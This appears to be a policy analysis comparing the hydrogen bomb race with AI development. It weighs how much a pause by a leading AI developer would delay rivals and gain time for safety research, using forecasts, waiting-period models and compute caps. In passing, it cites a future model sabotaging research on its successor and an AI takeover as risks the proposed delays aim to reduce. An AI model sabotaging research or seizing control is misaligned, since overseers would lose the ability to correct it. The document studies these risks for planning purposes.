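In reality, the United States tested Mike, the first true hydrogen bomb, on 1 November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a less powerful bomb that used some fusion in August 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. York's "most probable" alternative delays the 1955 test, because Soviet scientists would have had no American success to spur them on. His "worst plausible" alternative leaves the Soviet dates unchanged.

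| | What happened | Most probable alternative | Worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| First American hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet hydrogen bomb | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |
| Who is ahead | United States, by three years | United States, by about one to three years | Anywhere from the United States by two months to the Soviet Union by five |

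The American dates depend on the Soviet test of August 1953. York expected that the United States would have detected it at once, recognised that it involved fusion, and started a crash programme. The original programme had taken 33 months from Truman's decision to the Mike test. York thought a later one would have taken 25 to 32 months, because it would have had faster computers, more theoretical work and results from tests of small fusion reactions.

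York didn't think it would have mattered if the Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen bomb a few months before the United States. Building a large stock of bombs takes years after the first test, and the United States had more production capacity. It also had many fission bombs, including a 500-kiloton design that was more powerful than the Soviet bomb of August 1953.

York's worst case depends heavily on the warning the United States got from the Soviet test of August 1953. That test came 27 months before the Soviet hydrogen bomb of November 1955, about as long as the United States would have needed to catch up. If the Soviet Union had gone straight to the hydrogen bomb, the United States would have started only in November 1955 and finished about two to two and a half years behind.

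Later evidence suggests that York may have underestimated the effect of restraint in one respect. In his account, both countries started high-priority programmes at about the same time. But Goncharov, who worked on the Soviet bomb, writes in *The Race Accelerates* that Soviet leaders put off new decisions about a hydrogen bomb until Truman announced the American programme. A Soviet committee took up the matter within four days, and the government ordered development on 26 February 1950. However, Soviet scientists had been studying the idea for years and had recommendations ready by mid-1949, so American silence might only have postponed the order.

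### Whether the fallout gave the secret away

York wrote that Mike might have helped the Soviet Union because it showed that a much better design existed and because Soviet scientists might have learned something about that design from the fallout. In *The Advisors*, the 1976 book that grew out of his article, he called it "very probable" that the Soviet bomb would have come "very much later" without an American test.

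*The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) makes the case that the Soviet Union learned about the hydrogen bomb's design from the fallout of the American Mike test. It relies largely on interviews with Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war. Bethe said that competent scientists could have inferred an essential feature of the design from the debris. He thought they would have needed about three years to use it, which was the time between Mike and the Soviet bomb. Oppenheimer had also expected the Soviet Union to learn a lot from the fallout, and Vannevar Bush, a senior science adviser, had urged the government to postpone the test.

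Bethe added that the British had found the idea by studying debris the Americans had given them from the Soviet test of 1955. He remembered the British taking about three years as well, but Britain tested a bomb after only 18 months. He admitted that he couldn't prove his theory about the Soviet Union. Hirsch and Mathews conclude only that the information was available, not that Soviet scientists used it.

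De Geer (1991), in *The Radioactive Signature of the Hydrogen Bomb*, agreed that fallout had probably helped to spread the technology, but doubted that the clue Bethe emphasised was enough. De Geer worked at a Swedish defence laboratory, where researchers knew from theory that the fuel must be highly compressed but had not rediscovered the American method of compressing it.

Soviet documents are a more serious problem for the theory. *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands* (Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues, 1955) describes the first comprehensive Soviet study of American fallout, which began only in March 1954. Soviet scientists had collected a trace of Mike's debris in March 1953, months after the explosion. For the 1954 study, aircraft flew 390,000 kilometres to gather dust from a new series of American tests. Kurchatov and colleagues concluded that three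 of the bombs were similar to the Soviet device of August 1953, though the American design was very different. By the time they reported this, Soviet designers had had their own version of the American idea for most of a year.

*The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) finds nothing in the declassified records to suggest that Soviet scientists had insight into American designs. Even after they developed a similar design, they weren't sure the American bombs worked the same way. The records are incomplete, but they make it unlikely that fallout from the American "Mike" test revealed the design.

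Other theories remain. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* compares three explanations: an old intelligence report, a later spy, and independent discovery by the physicist Andrei Sakharov. No documents from the crucial months survive to settle the matter. A 2008 book also blamed a spy at Los Alamos, but historians called its case sketchy, according to Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008).

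### What Soviet scientists learned from American success

Even with detailed information about a leader's work, a follower can copy the wrong design or fail to recognise the right idea. The Soviet Union got such information about early American work from the spy Klaus Fuchs. American calculations showed in 1950 that the design Fuchs had known best wouldn't work, but Soviet scientists kept studying their own version until the end of 1953. Goncharov says that Fuchs had also passed on an early form of an idea that later proved essential, but the Soviet team treated it as a backup and never analysed it.

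Successful American tests gave the Soviet programme less detail but may have helped it more. A month after the Mike test, Lavrenti Beria, the head of the Soviet programme, ordered his scientists to put every effort into the bomb they were already developing. In March 1954 the United States tested Bravo, a 15-megaton bomb. According to Goncharov, this finally convinced Soviet designers that an effective method existed. They had ruled out their other approaches, so they concentrated on the one that remained and found the solution by April.

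The Scientific American article objects that nothing shows anyone in the Soviet project realised in 1954 how much more powerful the American bombs were. But Kurchatov and colleagues mention that Viktor Davidenko, one of the project's scientists, had assumed a yield of 17 megatons when estimating fallout, so at least he evidently had a good idea of the difference.

It is harder to say how long the Soviet Union would have taken without Mike and Bravo. Soviet scientists had begun looking for this kind of design before Mike, and in January 1954, before Bravo, they sketched one that lacked only the right way to transfer energy. Wellerstein and Geist think that experience with the August 1953 bomb helped the scientists arrive at the design. York's estimate of a two- or three-year delay therefore seems too long, assuming the Soviet programme otherwise stayed on schedule. A delay of some months to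 a year or two seems more plausible.

Some countries were slow to build a hydrogen bomb even though they knew it was possible. The table shows the time from each country's first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb, counting the May 1957 test as Britain's first, as De Geer does.

| Country | First atomic test | First hydrogen bomb | Months | Share of the American time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 88 | 100% |
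| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 75 | 85% |
| Britain | October 1952 | May 1957 | 55 | 63% |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 32 | 37% |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 102 | 117% |

These intervals partly reflect how hard each country tried, not just how long imitation takes. But they vary about as much as the imitation costs that Mansfield and colleagues found, and France took longer than the United States, which had to invent the hydrogen bomb.

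### How far the precedent applies to AI

Soviet designers learned from the US Bravo test that a method existed, much as DeepSeek did from OpenAI's o1. A developer that pauses later can't withdraw that kind of information.

York's method of estimating the worst case also applies to AI. He took the rival's fastest plausible schedule, asked when the leader would notice, and added the time the leader would need to recover. If a paused AI developer had two months' warning that a rival would pass it, and needed six months to restart and build a better model, it would be behind for about four months. These numbers are illustrative, but a developer could estimate its own. It could also shorten the recovery by continuing small experiments during the pause, as the United States in York's scenario would have done with fission bombs.

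AI developers are likely to get less warning of a rival's progress than nuclear powers did. Atmospheric nuclear tests were hard to hide, but a company can train and use a model without outsiders noticing, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos Preview. Evaluators embedded with rivals could give earlier warning, but only if the rivals let them in.

Being second for a while could also matter more in AI than it did with the hydrogen bomb. York counted on the existing American arsenal to deter an attack, and on the Soviet Union needing years to build many bombs. An AI company that has enough chips doesn't need a similar build-up. People who fear what a rival would do with a short lead could accept all of York's dates and still reject his conclusion.

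The hydrogen bomb race involved only two governments at first, and Truman could decide for the whole United States. An AI company can't decide for its near-peer rivals. Unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, it also has customers who might leave if it slows down.

The hydrogen bomb is a poor guide to how much a pause would slow a follower that depends on copying, because the American bomb programme was secret. Soviet scientists had to search the sky for traces of American bombs, while AI developers sell access to their models. If the United States had stopped testing, the Soviet programme would have lost encouragement and a few clues. A Chinese developer would lose more if new American models stopped appearing, because it would also lose its newest training material. The Soviet Union was closer to a rival whose progress is largely homegrown, though even its programme probably moved faster because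 of what it learned from the American one.

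## Forecasts of how much delay safety needs and what a lead can supply

York could estimate what the United States would have lost by holding back because he knew roughly how long it took to build a hydrogen bomb, but nobody knows how long it will take to make much more capable AI safe. A leader deciding whether to slow down has to compare how many months of delay safety work needs with how many it can spare before a follower catches up, and both numbers are uncertain.

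In September, Amodei suggested that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project thinks much more time is needed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues on the group's behalf that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends, rather than predicts, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

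| Quantity | Months |
|---|---|
| Extra time that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk | 12–24 |
| Delay in the *AI 2040* scenario | about 120 |
| Current Chinese lag, on most estimates | 3–9 |
| Time a halted American leader might stay ahead, from the earlier catch-up formula | 8–15 |
| Lead that Anthropic thinks stricter controls might secure | 12–24 |

Even on the more favourable catch-up estimates, a leader that halted could provide little more delay than the lower end of Amodei's range, and it would then have no lead left. All of the catch-up estimates are far below ten years.

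### Why estimates of the time needed differ

Amodei wants the time now because today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn from them how alignment goes wrong. He added in November that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland doesn't think researchers, even with AI's help, are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence.

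Amodei and Lifland disagree less than the gap between their estimates implies, because the estimates partly concern different levels of risk. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that two years of work would cut the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 10%, and another eight would cut it to 1%. Amodei would be right that two years greatly reduces the risk, and Lifland would also be right that making it very small takes many years. The length of delay someone wants therefore depends on how much risk they will accept as well as on how fast they expect research to go.

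AI could shorten the wait by doing some of the safety research. *Should we pace AI self improvement* describes a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas about an open safety problem. With five to seven days each, the models improved performance by 97%, and two human researchers improved it by 23%. This is encouraging, but the result covers only one problem, and that problem has a measurable score. Lifland worries about aligning systems much more capable than the researchers checking them, where it is harder to tell a good answer from a merely convincing one.

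A developer can also gain some safety by using compute instead of time. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that moves compute from its customers to safety research, most of it early on, without delaying any new capability. In the model, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a lower starting risk. Gan also tested rules that cut capability research as well, and the best of these did at most one percentage point better under the same limit on customers' losses.

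This would reduce the leader's revenue but not its lead, so it makes sense whatever one believes about copying. However, a great deal of risk would remain. A laboratory that began with a 75% chance of catastrophe would still face about a 50% chance, and the starting figures are assumptions.

### How the AI Futures model turns a rule into a delay

The AI Futures Project uses a computer model to estimate how much time a particular rule would gain. It works roughly as follows:

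1. The model tracks effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in methods.
2. Each milestone has a threshold of effective compute. One milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
3. As AI improves, it speeds up the research that produces better methods, so effective compute grows faster.
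4. The forecasters run the model with and without a rule and compare the dates of each milestone. They repeat this for many combinations of assumptions and report the median delay.

The thresholds are hard to set. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They estimate how long the uplift minus one takes to double, then extend that trend. If engineers today work 1.5 times as fast with AI as without it, and the uplift minus one doubles every six months, they will work twice as fast with AI as without it in six months, three times as fast in 12 and five times as fast in 18.

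The table shows how long two later milestones would be delayed if companies had to wait before using a new model for research. A Superhuman AI Researcher can fully automate AI research, and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day waiting period, as Amodei proposes for a law | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
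| 14-day waiting period, as Anthropic has adopted | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

All of these figures are medians of wide distributions. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies the same model separately to superintelligence and finds that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The second run checks the calculation but is not independent evidence, since any mistake in the model would affect both sets of results.

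The delays are short because research continues during the wait, using the best model that has already finished its wait, which is only slightly behind the new one. The delays are longer for later milestones, presumably because the lost time builds up over successive generations of models, and because a model two months out of date is further behind when progress is fast.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines six more generations of Claude once AI begins improving itself. If each 14-day wait held everything up for the full 14 days, the total delay would be 84 days, which is the upper limit in this scenario. The 37 days that Gould and Bostock found is less than half of that.

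Anthropic's pretraining delay gains even less time. Lifland reports that a six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company can start the run with better methods and make up most of the lost time.

By these estimates, Amodei's proposed waiting period would supply only a fraction of the year or two he wants. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026), from the same group, propose capping capability research at 15% of each company's compute, with auditors checking how companies use their chips. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year would most likely still be too short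 to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a longer-lasting arrangement in place.

### What the delay estimates depend on

Lifland generously assumed that the waiting period would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. Anthropic's 14-day rule covers only models that advance the frontier. A company under such a rule could make many improvements too small to trigger the wait, so the real delay might be shorter.

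The start date matters because automation may be close. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, revised their forecasts in November after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. They now expect full automation of AI research in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

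The new estimate surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. Their new methods also give different dates. Extending recent trends gives dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match the 1.7 figure, and a later date when the runs must also match a weaker effect in May. If February is right, a rule that began in January would have almost no time to work.

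Another important assumption is how much of the recent speed comes from AI and how much from chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Doubling labour alone, whether human or AI, makes progress 1.46 times as fast, and doubling compute as well makes it twice as fast. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to buy more compute as AI made its researchers more productive. After counting that extra compute, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. On a multiplicative scale, half of a doubling is a factor of about 1.4, compared with the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use.

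This makes a waiting period look weaker and a compute cap stronger, because a waiting period mainly limits the AI that researchers can use. Larsen and Dean's example company spends 64% of its compute on capability research. By Tadepalli's formula, cutting that to 15% would slow progress to about 52% of its old speed, even if the company kept all its research labour. AI researchers also run on this compute, so the real slowdown would be larger. If human and AI labour together fell in the same proportion as compute, progress would slow to 23% of its old speed.

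elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine the two measures. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect in the long run, as AI does more of the work.

### What a month of lead is worth when AI does the research

A faster leader makes more progress in each month of its lead. At 1.7 times the old pace, a one-month lead over a near-peer rival equals 1.7 months of progress at the old pace. If automation made research ten times as fast, the same lead would equal ten months. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, an older talk, suggests that full automation might speed up software progress about tenfold, though costly experiments, the time needed to retrain models and the growing difficulty of finding improvements could prevent this. Tadepalli's formula implies that a tenfold speedup without extra compute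 would require about 66 times as much research labour.

How long the acceleration lasts depends partly on r, the returns to software research. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* includes r in its model of AI improving AI software. If doubling the research done so far more than doubles software efficiency, progress can keep accelerating without more chips. If efficiency less than doubles, progress slows unless something else adds to the research effort. The model also allows for physical limits and for the fact that a thousand AI researchers working at once achieve less than a thousand times as much as one.

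Faster research at the leading developers makes the leader more reluctant to stop, because a near-peer rival with the same AI would gain more in each month of the halt. But if AI can do safety research well, a one-month halt late in the process could produce more safety work than several months would today. The leader therefore has a reason to save some of its lead for later, provided researchers can trust the AI doing the work.

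The effect of research AI on followers that copy depends on whether they have it too. Suppose that, in the earlier worked example with a homegrown share of 0.2, the leader speeds up by a factor of 1.7 before halting, while the follower's own research does not speed up. The calendar lag would eventually rise only from 6 to 6.6 months, but the catch-up time would rise from 12.1 to 16.1 months. This strengthens the argument that followers would slow down too, because the follower's own research is now a smaller fraction of the leader's speed. If AI speeds up both sides' research equally, the catch-up time stays at 12.1 months.

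The argument becomes weaker once the follower has an AI that can do research by itself. If the leader halts just after releasing an AI that makes research ten times as fast, the follower copies it and its own research speeds up from 0.2 to 2 times the leader's pace before automation. It then no longer needs anything from the leader. If the leader instead halts one month of progress short of such an AI, the follower catches up after 12.1 months and then needs another five months of its own research to reach that AI. A leader relying on followers to slow down when they run out of things to copy should therefore stop before it releases AI that can automate research, or at least keep that AI to itself.

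Keeping it private may not be possible, since Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal at least the training recipe.

Even with the same AI, the follower would have fewer chips to run it on. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Parrack thinks this 3.5-fold advantage would make the American laboratory's research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, which is close to what the square-root rule in Gan's earlier models would give.

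It also means that a follower with fully automated research could have a homegrown share of about 53%, however much it relied on copying before. If it started six months behind, it would catch a halted leader in 8.1 months. Automated research would replace much of what followers now get by copying, leaving chips as the leader's main advantage. Parrack also considers that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate, which would shrink that advantage further.

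### Pausing now and negotiating

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious. The United States would then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. The AI Futures Project calls this fallback Plan B.

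The plan assumes that if the talks failed, the United States could still be ahead when it resumed development. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt and then resume in a worse position. The longer the talks last, the greater this risk becomes. In the worked example, a six-month halt used up most of a six-month lead, so Plan B would begin with almost no room to go slowly. A shorter deadline would preserve more of the lead but leave less time to reach an agreement.

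If the talks succeeded, it would matter much less whether rivals depend on copying the leader. The plan in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* deliberately gives up the lead by making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. Its safety depends on detecting anyone who secretly restarts development. An early pause makes the most sense if AI will soon accelerate its own development, because waiting would mean negotiating after both sides had more powerful AI.

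### Slowing down in one country

A government could slow down its own companies without waiting for another country to agree. In August the AI Futures Project suggested four ways to do this in the United States. The simplest is a temporary halt to improving models, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. It could instead require them to devote, say, 70% of their compute to customers and 25% to safety research with published results. A third is the nine-month wait mentioned earlier, which would also delay when a model could sabotage research on its successor.

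The last option is a cap on risk, with outside assessors judging each company. The group's example is a cap of 1% existential risk a month, which is about 11% over a year.

The AI Futures Project expects domestic rules to slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. How much the rules slow China depends on its homegrown share. A leader at half speed kept a small lead over the follower in the worked example, whose share was 0.2, but would eventually lose its lead to one with a share of 0.5.

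Parrack's figures give another way to test a domestic cap. If a leading American laboratory has 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, 15% of its compute equals about 53% of the counterpart's total. The American laboratory could roughly match a Chinese one that used half its compute for research, but not one that used nearly all of it. This comparison assumes equal capability, so it leaves out any existing lead, which would help the American laboratory, and copying, which would help the Chinese one.

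Parrack concludes that the United States has room to slow down, and that doing so might reduce its overall speed only slightly. OpenAI lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a release it cancelled over safety concerns in late September. A steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks. It would also give laboratories time to protect their models from theft. Parrack thinks the American lead is hardly real without that protection.

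### Building a larger lead first

In May, Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028. In the first, tighter controls on chips and distillation have worked, and the American lead is still growing. China doesn't get the abilities of new American models until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies time to set rules. In the second, the American government has not acted, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Chinese companies keep training on American chips, distilling American models, and using those models in their own research.

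Anthropic assumes that followers depend heavily on American help and could not easily replace it. It expects Huawei to produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also expects AI-driven research to increase the advantage, because more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better methods and then to better AI researchers. If this is right, a lead built now would grow on its own and be worth far more in 2028 than today. Anthropic thinks a large lead would also improve the prospects for working with China on safety.

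A lead measured in calendar time can't grow by more than one month per month, even if followers make no progress. A six-month lead in December 2026 could therefore reach 12 months no earlier than June 2027 and 24 months no earlier than June 2028. If followers continued at half the leader's speed, those dates would be December 2027 and December 2029. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to automate AI research in 2027, so the leader could gain much of this lead after the period when it would most want to use it.

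By November, Amodei was recommending a slowdown and chip controls together. He answers worries about China by arguing that America has other ways to restrain its rival and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz agrees. Doing both at once avoids waiting for a longer lead, but the controls must then work quickly enough to replace the lead lost to the slowdown.

### Continuing at full speed

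A leader that doesn't slow down keeps its lead for the moment and may be the first to automate its research. Continuing at full speed is the best way to stay ahead if followers do most of their own research, a brief lead in automated research would be decisive, and safety work can keep up without extra time. The forecasts that research will accelerate support the idea that a brief lead would be decisive, but they make it harder to believe that safety work can keep up, since safety researchers would have fewer months to prepare for each new level of ability.

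The case is weaker if followers depend on copying, since faster releases speed them up too. The risk of theft also counts against rushing.

Parrack questions whether a lead of a few months is worth so much. Even if Chinese and American models were equally capable, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China, including ones that defend its computer systems. This larger workforce would matter a great deal if the economic and military effects of AI took years to appear, but it would matter little if the first country to automate AI research could turn a few months' lead into a permanent advantage.
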